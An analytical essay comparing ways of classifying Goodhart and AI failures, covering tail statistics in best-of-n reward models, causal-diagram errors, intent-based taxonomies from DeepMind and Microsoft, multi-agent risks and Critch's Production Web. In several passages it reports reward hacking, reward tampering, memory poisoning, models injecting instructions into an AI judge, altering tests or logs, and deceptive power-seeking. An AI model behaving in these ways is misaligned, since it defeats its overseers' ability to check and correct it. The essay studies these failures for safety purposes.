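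In the last row of the table, V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error tends to be large when V is small. At a threshold of m, the expected V is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b is larger when the error's tail is thinner. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected V is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.0001 when b is 5. A thinner tail is therefore more harmful here, the reverse of the independent case, so someone who measured only the thickness of the error's tail would misjudge which error is worse.

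Dependence can also make V fall when every tail is light. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models best-of-n sampling as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the mean matters most when n is small and the standard deviation when n is large. If correct answers average one point more, but the standard deviation of incorrect answers is 0.3 points larger, the best incorrect answer scores roughly as high as the best correct one at n = exp(1²/(2 × 0.3²)), or about 260. Beyond that, more samples make the chosen answer more likely to be wrong.

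Real reward models often have this pattern. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but in many settings the scores of incorrect answers varied more. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous V. If the error is normal but its spread depends on V, heavy selection moves V to the value where the spread is largest. If that value is below average, choosing at random would do better. In one of their simulations where selection failed, U still ranked pairs of options correctly 83 percent of the time.

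This evidence favors the statistical approach, but not its simplest version, which is to check only whether the error has a heavy tail. It is more useful to know the expected V at each level of U, up to the levels the optimizer will reach. This expectation depends on V and the error jointly.

### Errors of structure, function and randomness

A joint distribution is enough to predict the effect of selection, but predicting the effect of intervention also requires a causal diagram. The third column of the first table, for example, depends on V causing U and not the other way round. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, argues that choosing U and V as generic random functions produces no Goodhart effect without further assumptions, and recommends working with causal diagrams instead. Its example is the story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and turned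 out masses of tiny, useless ones. In a simplified diagram, the economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength, so a target for number alone lets the factory sacrifice size and strength.

In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns from data without knowing the causal structure behind them can end up optimizing a proxy at odds with the goal. They distinguish three structures in which this happens. One is ordinary confounding, where a hidden factor influences several of the variables. They call the other two mirror confounding and a cascading structure.

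The most ambitious scheme of this kind sorts failures by which part of the causal diagram the designer got wrong. Mateusz Bagiński wrote it up from ideas by Justin Shovelain, a colleague at the research organization Convergence Analysis.

- An error of structure is a mistake about which variables exist or which causes which. Researchers long suspected that the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's patients help to cause the disease, and they developed drugs to remove them. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help.
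- An error of function is a mistake about how strongly, or in what shape, one variable affects another. Biologists once expected an animal's metabolic rate to grow with the 2/3 power of its mass, but the better figure is 3/4. For an animal a thousand times heavier than another, the first rule predicts a metabolic rate 100 times as high and the second about 180 times.
- An error of randomness is a mistake about the distribution of the chance factors. A safety planner who assumes that the severity of accidents has a thin tail, when in fact it has a heavy one, will be unprepared for the worst accidents.

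The order is deliberate, because getting the function right requires the right variables and arrows, and getting the randomness right requires more or less the right function.

The scheme's second question is when the designer's picture went wrong. Suppose a lender has learned a rule relating applicants' reported income to repayment. If the rule was wrong from the start, that is a learning failure. If it was right when the lender learned it but out of date by the time of use, perhaps because of a recession, that is a transfer failure. If it stayed right until the lender acted on it, for example by lending so much that house prices rose and changed who could repay, that is a non-interference failure. Strictly speaking, intervening on a variable can't change a correct causal diagram, so Mateusz treats such cases as a sign that the diagram left something out. Combining the two questions gives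 nine kinds of failure.

None of the nine applies only to adversaries. Mateusz lists both changes in the environment and "some processes optimized against the agent" as reasons for a transfer failure, and describes Garrabrant's adversarial type as a special case of an environment that differs between learning and intervention. If applicants discover the lender's rule and start to exaggerate their incomes, the rule stops being accurate for new applicants, much as it would in a recession. In both cases, the lender has to learn a new relationship between reported income and repayment.

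Errors of randomness can also involve adversaries. A designer may model part of a system as noise when someone is choosing its values to do harm. Precautions that are adequate against chance will then probably fail, because the worst combination rarely occurs by chance, but an opponent looks for it. The scheme classifies this too as a mistake about a distribution. That description may leave out something important about people who respond strategically, but it lets the scheme cover every such case without defining an agent.

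The scheme also covers the rest of Garrabrant's list. Causal failure is an error of structure, and extremal failure is an error of function. Regressional failure is harder to place. Mateusz counts it as structural, arguing that the "noise" is really a second path by which the intervention affects the measure without going through the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the same noise as a random error with a distribution, and in this scheme underestimating its tail would be an error of randomness. So two people who sort by mechanism and agree on all the facts can still classify a case differently, but they could trace the disagreement to how each drew the diagram.

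### Whether anyone can know the mechanism in advance

Knowing the mechanism is of limited use if designers learn it only after the harm has occurred. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge this problem. Estimating the tail of the error requires many samples, but extreme errors are rare and the available samples are often biased. Designers also have to find out whether the error depends on V. The worst difficulty is that the error is the difference between U and V, and in practice nobody observes V. Majka and El-Mhamdi make the same point about real-world settings in general.

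Causal diagrams have a similar problem. According to Mateusz, someone who knew all the relevant facts about the interventions, the target and the measurements could in principle choose the best intervention. A designer who could predict which of the nine kinds of failure would occur would therefore already know how to avoid it. On this view, the labels are useful for little besides post-mortems.

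Gui and colleagues have proved part of the objection. Two proxies can behave identically except among the top 0.1 percent of options. If a designer picks the best of 10 candidates, the expected V under the two proxies can differ by at most 1 percent of V's range. With 1,000 candidates, the difference can be as large as 63 percent. A test on a small pool can't distinguish the two proxies, so no finite pool of examples can guarantee that V will keep rising in larger pools.

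The same calculation gives a partial answer, however, because someone who will only ever choose among 10 candidates doesn't need to know what happens in the top 0.1 percent. Only the part of the tail that the optimizer will reach matters, and the designer decides how far that is. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that best-of-n sampling moves into the tail slowly. If the chance of a score above x falls off like exp(−x^θ), the highest score among n answers grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). For a heavy tail with θ = 1/2, going from a thousand candidates to a million only quadruples this bound. V can still fall back to its average, but the designer has more opportunity to notice.

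Gui and colleagues also tested whether a designer can detect a bad tail before using the proxy at full strength. They used 13 reward models and five sets of tasks for which a program can check whether an answer is correct, with 32 answers to each question. On half of the data, they checked the four highest-scoring answers to each question. If those answers were correct less often than the average answer, the researchers set a limit on n and tested it on the other half. Six of the 65 combinations of model and task set had a bad tail, all on the same set of programming problems. In those six, the limit raised the share of correct choices by about 9 percentage points compared with always taking the highest-scoring of the 32 answers.

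This is good evidence that the mechanism can sometimes be detected in advance, but weaker evidence that one has to look for it specifically. Gui and colleagues compared their tail measure with ordinary ranking accuracy, which is how often the reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. Given one case where a limit would help and one where it wouldn't, the tail measure correctly identified the case where it would help 98 percent of the time, and ranking accuracy did so 97 percent of the time. Unlike ranking accuracy, the tail measure also indicates which values of n are dangerous.

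Both measures require a sample of answers already marked as correct or incorrect. Other researchers try to work without such a sample. Hsu, Lei and Chen, in *Best-of-Tails* (2026), estimate the shape of the tail from the scores for each prompt and use it to decide how aggressively to select. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. If the other distribution has the larger spread, they calculate the point at which incorrect answers should catch up and stop sampling there. On a reward model especially prone to this failure, their method beat ordinary best-of-n and used fewer samples where more sampling would have lowered accuracy. Where more sampling would have kept helping, the method did not improve accuracy.

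Methods that use scores alone need care, because a long tail of high scores may consist of excellent answers or terrible ones, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. In tests by Gui and colleagues, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores was worse than a coin toss at predicting where a limit would help. Yano and colleagues get around this problem by assuming that correct answers have the higher average score. That is usually true of good reward models, but they accept that the method needs more work for cases where it isn't, and for scores that don't form two groups.

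A designer can test parts of a causal diagram by experiment. Gui and colleagues found a failure of this kind when they gave a reward model, Tulu-3 8B, the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. With the questions included, the accuracy of the selected answer had peaked at n = 64 and hardly declined after that. Without them, it peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower by n = 256. The missing question was not enough to explain this decline. When they masked the question but kept the usual conversation format, in which a user's message comes before the answer, the decline shrank to less than one point, which was within the margin of error. The change of format may therefore have been partly responsible. Experiments like this need answers that someone can check, so they are easiest in mathematics and programming and hardest for open-ended requests, where developers must rely on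 a proxy.

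## The case for sorting by agency

The faulty till and the dishonest manager both add zeros to a shop's sales figures, but they differ in what happens once head office starts checking. Suppose it checks any month in which a shop reports more than five times its usual sales. The till goes on adding zeros, and the check catches every one. The manager hears about the rule and starts reporting four times the usual sales instead. To predict this difference, head office would have needed to know whether someone wanted the figures to be wrong. It could not have predicted it from the old figures alone, because they date from before the rule.

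People who sort failures by agency therefore first ask who, if anyone, wants the failure. If there is such a party, they also need to know what it can do and whether it will find out about the defense.

### An opponent who moves second

Let L(d, x) be the loss when a designer has chosen defense d and case x comes up. If nobody is trying to cause harm, x comes from some distribution, and the designer should choose the d with the lowest average loss. An opponent who has seen d will instead pick the x with the highest loss, so the designer should choose the d for which that highest loss is smallest. Tests on typical cases estimate the average loss but may reveal very little about the maximum.

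Suppose a spam filter lets through one spam message in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 typical spam messages has a 1 percent chance of seeing the filter fail, and an office that receives 1,000 a day will see a failure about once every three years. But a spammer who discovers one message that gets through can send it a million times, and the same filter will then fail on every message from that spammer.

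Which of two defenses is better can also depend on whether there might be an opponent. Say an auditor has time to check nine of the ten sections in each report. If errors are accidental and equally likely in every section, the auditor will catch 90 percent of them whether they always skip section ten or skip a section at random. But an author who wants to hide an error, and knows the auditor always skips section ten, will put it there. The auditor will never catch that error unless they switch to skipping a section at random, which would catch it 90 percent of the time. The auditor could not learn that random skipping is better from a record of accidental errors, however long, because both rules catch the same share of them.

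Opponents also make it harder to judge how well a defense works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI systems that manipulate financial markets, for example by spoofing, which means placing orders and quickly canceling them to mislead other traders. Wang and Wellman (2020) found that spoofers could adapt to evade successive improved detectors, but only by misleading other traders less effectively. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a spammer who gets past a filter by using strange spellings that weaken the message. A detector that catches nobody can still be useful because it forces opponents to use weaker methods.

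### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from causing harm on a scale that affects all of humanity. It aims to group risks that call for similar measures. It separates misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent, because measures against bad human actors differ greatly from those against bad AI actors.

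| Area | What happens | Who wants the harm | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user | Keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI system | Better oversight in training |
| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm without realizing it | Nobody | Testing and other ordinary safety engineering |
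| Structural risks | People, organizations or AI systems interact in a harmful way, and no single one is at fault | Nobody | New norms and institutions |

A power cut could belong to any of the four categories. In Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake, an AI agent that runs the grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If the agent knew and hid the problem from its operators, that would be misalignment. If a hacker used AI to attack the grid, that would be misuse. If competing power companies had all cut maintenance to keep their prices down, the risk would be structural. Better maintenance records would prevent the mistake but not the hacker's attack.

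Shah and colleagues argue that where there is no adversary, testing and other standard safety practices can drastically reduce the risk, and should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. They say these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because "severe" is a very high bar. They also suggest making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, having a separate system verify that each action is safe, and deploying in stages, as the makers of self-driving cars do.

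They also expect defenses against adversaries to prevent harm from mistakes. The formula above supports this only if the defender counted the mistake among the possible cases, since a defense that keeps the maximum loss over those cases low also keeps the average low. For example, a password that keeps intruders away from a power plant's controls doesn't stop an authorized operator from pressing the wrong button.

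The argument about testing also holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. In an extremal failure they don't, whether or not there is an adversary. Deploying in stages helps, because each stage provides data from a slightly more demanding setting. Shah and colleagues accept that a mistake could still cause severe harm if an AI system developed a dangerous technology without realizing what the technology could do, or if armed forces deployed AI despite extreme stakes because their rivals were doing so.

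For misuse, they recommend a different test, in which a team attacks the safeguards. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team does. These advantages would have little point if harmful requests only arrived by chance.

It is less clear what counts as intent in misalignment. In their overview, Shah and colleagues describe the AI system as an adversary, but their full definition is much broader. A system "knows" that it is causing harm if the harm has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The system doesn't have to be able to state the reason. A loan model is misaligned if it rejects more applicants from a minority group because part of the model responds to their protected status. But if an assistant jokes about death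 to a user at a funeral, it has only made a mistake, because nobody told it about the funeral.

Few people would call the loan model an adversary, and it will not adapt to a new test, so the argument about opponents who adapt doesn't apply to everything in this area. The broad definition still has a practical advantage. Because the reasons for misalignment lie in the system, developers can examine the system to find out whether it is misaligned on a given input. For the other three areas, they also have to look at where and how people use it.

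Shah and colleagues avoid calling the four areas a categorization because they are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues would respond with measures from both areas, though they allow that some combinations may need measures of their own. The scheme fails two of the four standards for a classification, but it is meant to meet the most important one, which is to point to a fix that works.

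Other schemes also connect intent to remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists customer identity checks and stronger security among the measures against intentional harm. Its measures against unintentional harm include accountability mechanisms and analysis of past failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks by who or what bears primary responsibility: humans who misuse AI, AI systems that behave in unexpected ways, or complex interactions whose effects no single actor intended. But it acknowledges that many risks combine several causes or resist classification.

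Such schemes depend on information that analysts often lack. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from many documents, found that descriptions of risks often left the intent ambiguous or didn't mention it. Of the descriptions of AI concentrating power and distributing its benefits unfairly, 35 percent presented the outcome as intentional, 33 percent as unintentional and 31 percent as something else. Some of the writers may have been vague, but power could also become concentrated with or without intent, and a law against deliberate seizures of power would do little to prevent gradual, unintended concentration.

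### Microsoft's two taxonomies

Microsoft has sorted machine learning failures by intent in its own engineering. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert a system, and six unintentional ones, in which a system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe result.

Similar weaknesses appear on both lists. If an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model no longer recognizes a normal scan as normal, the failure is intentional. If a model can't cope with an image that happens to be noisy, the failure is unintentional. (Reward hacking is on the unintentional list, whereas Shah and colleagues count it as a source of misalignment, the area in which they describe the AI system as the adversary.)

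For each intentional failure, Siva Kumar and colleagues answer questions that would make no sense for an accident: whether the attack compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, how much the attacker has to know about the model, and whether the attacker needs unauthorized access. In seven of the eleven cases, the attacker doesn't need unauthorized access. In one study, for example, researchers added malicious samples to the data used to train a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Poisoning 8 percent of the data changed the dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients. Security staff who looked only for break-ins could miss an attack like this.

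According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft changed its software development process company-wide as a result. Machine learning engineers began using a threat model, a guide for identifying possible attacks before deployment. Security incident responders got a standard process for classifying weaknesses in machine learning systems. The taxonomy doesn't prescribe technical fixes, because the right defense depends on the situation and the threat. Both changes at Microsoft concern security, so the labels mainly helped the company decide when to look for a failure and who should handle it. This is good evidence that engineers can use the division, but much weaker evidence that it prevents failures.

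In 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy of failures in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It has two main groups. Security failures damage the agent's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures often harm users or society, for example when an agent gives some users worse service than others. The taxonomy also separates failures unique to agents from those shared with other AI systems. Intent is less prominent than in 2019. An attacker may well be behind a security failure, but Microsoft defines such failures by the damage, which an engineer can usually observe more easily than a motive.

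Microsoft considers memory poisoning an especially insidious failure. Some agents store information for later use, and an attacker can slip in malicious instructions that the agent later recalls and carries out. Microsoft suggests, among other measures, requiring outside authentication or validation for every change to the memory, limiting which parts of the system can access it, and controlling the format of what the agent stores. Occasional spot checks might be enough against accidental errors, but they are a poor defense against an attacker, who may need only one successful entry.

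### Failures among several agents

When several agents act in the same environment, their goals can partly conflict and partly agree. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) distinguishes five ways other agents' actions can leave an agent worse off by its own standards.

- In accidental steering, several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and together they cause a failure that the agent would not have caused alone.
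- In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. Scientists who would all benefit from each other's research may put so much effort into competing for grants that less research gets done.
- In adversarial optimization, an opponent understands how the victim makes decisions and steers it toward cases where it decides badly. Enron, the American energy company, took advantage of the known rules by which an automated electricity market set its prices.
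- In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent gives the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
- In goal co-option, an opponent controls the computer system on which the victim runs or relies, and can change the victim's reward, data or output.

Accidental steering and coordination failures don't require a hostile party. The three hostile modes differ in how much access the opponent has. Adversarial optimization can work with nothing more than knowledge of the victim, while spoofing requires a way to influence its data and co-option requires control of its machinery. The labels therefore also suggest what a defender should protect. (Manheim traces all five modes to agents' imperfect models of one another.)

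One of Manheim's toy models shows how accidental steering can occur when every agent's own record looks perfect. Each agent i controls a quantity x_i and uses it as its proxy, so U_i = x_i. The agents share a true goal V, which depends on the sum S of their quantities. V equals a + S when S is at or below a threshold T, and a − S when S is above it.

Let a be 0 and T be 100, and suppose that ten agents each start at 9, so that V is 90. One after another they go up to 10, and V rises by one point each time, until it reaches 100. Then one agent goes up to 11, which raises its proxy by 10 percent but drops V from 100 to −101. No agent could have found the threshold by studying its own quantity, because the threshold applies to a total that none of them can see. Manheim's real-world example is overfishing, where each group sees only its local fish until the population collapses across all the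 regions.

The remedy depends on what the agents want, even though the equation for V is the same in each case. If they all want to stay below the threshold, someone can publish the total, or set a cap of 10 for each agent, which lets them reach the best possible outcome. (The cap would have to change if an eleventh agent arrived.) If one agent would profit from a collapse, publishing the total would help that agent by showing it that one more unit is enough, and a cap would work only if someone could enforce it.

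Manheim makes a similar point about methods that limit optimization. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options instead of always taking the best one. This can help an agent avoid accidentally optimizing too far, but it is not an effective defense against others who try to exploit the agent, or against failures that arise when many agents interact.

Hammond and colleagues ask whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. When people want cooperation and the agents fail to cooperate, the failure is miscoordination if the agents have the same objective and conflict if their objectives only partly overlap. They define conflict as any outcome where at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off. If the agents cooperate where people want them to compete, the failure is collusion.

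Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One copy learned to move to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each model followed a sensible rule, and the two had the same goal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats multi-agent risks as a separate class because some of them are absent when agents act alone and tests on single agents can't predict them.

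Evidence of collusion by pricing algorithms comes from German gas stations, which began to adopt them widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 percent across all markets with competition. The owners may not have planned this, because an algorithm can learn to collude on its own if colluding is profitable.

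If two forecasts are right, designers can also use agents' goals to predict whether a failure will fade or grow as AI improves, which they could not learn from the distribution of past errors. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing the objectives that cause them. Shah and colleagues similarly expect more capable systems to make fewer mistakes.

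Some remedies also make sense only for parties with interests of their own. *Institutional AI* (2026) is about collusion between language models in simulated markets. It draws on work by Idowu and colleagues, who looked for AI counterparts to measures against human cartels. One such measure is leniency for members who report the others. It works by giving each member a reason to betray the rest, so it could not fix an error from a noisy sensor.

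But the agents' goals alone do not explain how a failure happens, so Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, including unequal information, destabilizing feedback and weak security. They describe these factors as largely independent of the agents' incentives. Unequal information, for example, can cause miscoordination between agents with the same goal or conflict between rivals.

### Disasters that nobody wants

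The AI researcher Andrew Critch raised a problem for all such schemes in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He argues that some disasters could happen without any one agent causing them, because the process leading to them would continue whichever agents carried out the steps. A harmless example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, that person catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. To keep one member away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

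Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web. Companies start using AI to automate management, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other. People get plenty of cheap goods but gradually lose track of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, the companies automate engineering before management, and the ending is the same. Nobody in the story sets out to harm humanity, and replacing one company with a more cautious one would achieve little, because competitors would overtake the cautious one.

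Critch accepts that the combined behavior of many agents could also explain the outcome, and regards this explanation and the one based on the process as complementary. The first suggests giving each agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure. Critch considers both measures valuable and arguably necessary.

One reviewer called the post among the most important ever written on the subject because it shows that serious problems can arise even where agency doesn't matter, but doubted Critch's assumption that companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, the reviewer argued, and customers may resist. Another reader replied that the biggest problems do involve agency and that the post distracts from them. The stories can't resolve this disagreement, because they show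 only that such a disaster is conceivable, not how likely it is.

Shah and colleagues' category of structural risks seems to answer the objection only in part. It covers harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls, and the Production Web fits this description well. But their fuller account also requires the cause to act over a long enough period that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it, and some of Critch's other stories don't meet this condition.

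In one of them, the "flash war", two countries deter each other by threatening all-out retaliation. One country's detection system wrongly reports an attack, and the war that follows kills everyone. The result is the same whether machines or people decide to retaliate, because the people have orders to do so. The false alarm is sudden, and a better detector would have prevented this war, so the war is mainly a mistake under Shah and colleagues' definitions. Engineers who went by that label would build more reliable detectors, which Critch agrees would help. But however reliable the detectors are, a single false alarm could still start a war until the two countries find a way to pause and verify an attack.

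Most of Critch's cases fit the "structural" category, but the category also offers little help in finding remedies. Misuse and misalignment each involve a party that developers can block or retrain. Structural risks mainly share the lack of such a party. Shah and colleagues give examples ranging from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy. They acknowledge that such risks often need individual solutions, and they leave the whole area for future work.

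The law has a similar gap. Hammond and colleagues note that if neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent intended a harm or should reasonably have expected it, it is possible that neither would be liable. If several agents contributed to the harm, a court would also have to decide how to divide responsibility.

Critch advises looking for the control loop that keeps a process going. In the Production Web the loop is competition, which rewards companies that automate and eliminates those that don't. A government could try to weaken this loop without knowing which company will be ahead. But to find the loop, it would have to work out what causes what, as people who sort by mechanism do.

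Someone who wanted to keep sorting by agency could instead treat the whole group as an agent. Hammond and colleagues ascribe goals to a group when this helps to predict its behavior. For example, it may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but useful to say that the colony does. Critch avoids treating these processes as agents because doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. Treating them as agents would also make it much less useful to ask who wants the failure, since nobody can arrest or retrain an economy.

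Yet an economy can get around a defense much as an opponent would. In a third version of the Production Web, governments demand more detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. No one designed this response to defeat the rules, but a regulator who tested the rules only on the companies' current behavior would make the same error as the tester of the spam filter. A designer therefore needs to ask separately whether anyone wants a failure and whether the system will adapt to a defense.

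## Proposals to combine the two or to sort by something else

Some proposals sort failures by the stage of development at which the error entered, or by the part of the system that a model exploits, instead of by statistics or agency. Others give each failure two labels, one for each of two separate questions.

### The step at which the error enters

Krakovna and Kumar added two descriptions of a system's objective to an existing scheme of three. The five range from what the designer wants to what the system does.

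1. The ideal specification is a perfect description of the designer's wishes.
2. The model specification is the best proxy that the chosen formalism allows, such as the best reward function that depends only on the variables in a simulation.
3. The design specification is the objective that the designer states.
4. The implementation specification is the code that runs.
5. The revealed specification is the objective that an observer would infer from the system's behavior.

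An error can enter at any of the four steps between them.

| Step | Problem | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism is too simple to express the goal | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer states a worse proxy than the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The running code has flaws that let the system tamper with its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The system does not behave as the code was meant to make it behave | None; a robustness problem |

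The main example of a badly stated proxy is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include it among 26 such anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*. Researchers rewarded an agent with the game's own score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average. Krakovna and Kumar call this extremal because the designer chose the score with ordinary racing in mind, and the agent's behavior was far from ordinary racing.

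They also count side effects as extremal. If a robot's reward has no term for a vase, the robot gets the same reward whether or not it breaks the vase, so many of the outcomes with the highest U have a lower V.

Tampering has a different causal diagram. In a test environment called Rocks & Diamonds, V is the number of diamonds the agent delivers to a goal area, and V normally determines U. But the agent can also change the reward function so that it rewards rocks, which raises U without changing V. Krakovna and Kumar recommend changing the diagram so that the agent gains nothing by tampering. For badly stated proxies, they recommend taking the proxy less literally, for example by adding a term for preferences the designer may have left out.

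The scheme helps to decide whose work needs correcting. A programmer can fix a bug in the reward code but not a formalism that has no way to express the goal. The match with the Goodhart types is less secure. Krakovna and Kumar had doubts about it themselves, noting that a poor formalism might be systematically wrong and so produce extremal failure at the first step. The boat circles the lagoon whichever step the error entered at, and the step depends on what the designer could use. If only the game's score was available, the designer had no better reward to choose and the error entered at the first step. If the boat's position on the course was also available, the error entered at the second. A bug that adds random noise to the reward would also break the match, since it enters with the code but causes regressional failure.

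Krakovna and Kumar were unsure which step adversarial failure belonged to, because an adversary can exploit any difference between U and V. They concluded that it could happen anywhere between the ideal specification and the running code. They separately discuss trained models that become optimizers with their own objectives. This problem belongs to the last step, since it can arise even if the code captures the designer's wishes perfectly. All four Goodhart types can then recur between the designer's objective and the model's. A model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later would be an adversarial case.

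*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes only two gaps. A trained system does not fully achieve the objective its developers trained it on, and that objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. This division avoids arguments over where one step ends and the next begins, but it puts the boat, the vase and the noisy bug under one heading.

### Technical cause and path to harm

Krakovna and Kumar later worked with Kenton, Shah and colleagues on *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), which surveyed accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In an accompanying post, they sorted the accounts separately by technical cause and by the path from that cause to the catastrophe.

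One technical cause is specification gaming, defined as bad feedback on the training data. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) emphasizes that this can happen even if the designer's specification is correct, in which case better feedback on the same training data would not help.

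Kenton and colleagues separate the two causes by counting feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. They accept the awkward consequence that a single bad rating among a huge number of good ones means a failure counts as specification gaming, even if that rating probably made no difference. The test also doesn't depend on the system's reasons, so rewarding a good answer counts as good feedback even if the model gave it only to hide its real aims.

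Catastrophe can come from a single AI system that seeks power in pursuit of a goal its designers did not intend, or from many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop, as in Critch's Production Web. Five of the accounts combined both technical causes with power-seeking. None combined goal misgeneralization with harm from many interacting systems, a gap that a single list of types would not have revealed. Kenton and colleagues suggested that someone should work out what such a scenario would look like.

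The path is not quite the same as agency, though a power-seeking system comes close to being an adversary. In the discussion of the post, one commenter doubted that the power-seeking story needed so much planning, because training on human approval already favors actions that deceive people. One of the researchers replied that it was useful to assume the system knows it is deceiving people, since developers could then try to get that knowledge out of it. The researcher was defending the category by the research it makes possible, and it could be useful in that way even if the commenter is right about how deception usually starts.

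### What the model exploits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts failures by what a model exploits, in four levels.

- At the feature level, the model exaggerates surface traits that tend to go with high scores, such as length.
- At the representation level, it takes a shortcut that earns the same score as real work. It might guess an answer and make up the reasoning.
- At the evaluator level, it exploits the weak points of whoever or whatever judges it, for example by putting instructions to an AI judge into its answer.
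- At the environment level, it changes the tests, tools or logs that people use to check its work.

The survey traces all four to evaluators giving the same score to many different behaviors. If a valid proof and a fabricated argument both get full marks, optimization will favor whichever is easier to produce.

Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, shows how the levels can help in choosing a remedy. Some models add phrases such as "you're right that", which a simple penalty should fix, according to the survey. Others construct arguments for what the user already believes and leave out the evidence against it. The survey places this at the representation level and predicts that it will need a more complex remedy. But its chapter on remedies is not organized by the four levels. It groups methods by whether they make the reward more detailed, limit optimization,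 or keep updating the evaluator as the model changes. Many of these methods apply at several levels, so an engineer who has identified the level still has to choose among them.

Agency also returns at the evaluator level, where the survey describes the model as starting to treat its judge as something to manipulate. An observer who sees only a flattering answer may not be able to tell whether the model has started doing this. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* avoids the problem by treating the proxy and the evaluator as the same thing, so two systems that exploit the same gap get the same diagnosis, regardless of what information each has about its judge.

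Dharna and colleagues use only two categories: flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints. The usual fix is a new reward in the first case and a repaired environment in the second. In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, for instance, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. After the researchers fixed this flaw in the reward, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

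Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, because the playing area had no edge. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues say they could easily have listed this as a flawed reward, but they put it with the environment failures because the fix changed both the environment and the reward. A label chosen this way cannot be used to predict the fix, because the fix has to be known first. They list CoastRunners as a flawed reward, but they think the boat would probably not have circled if the course had no lagoon.

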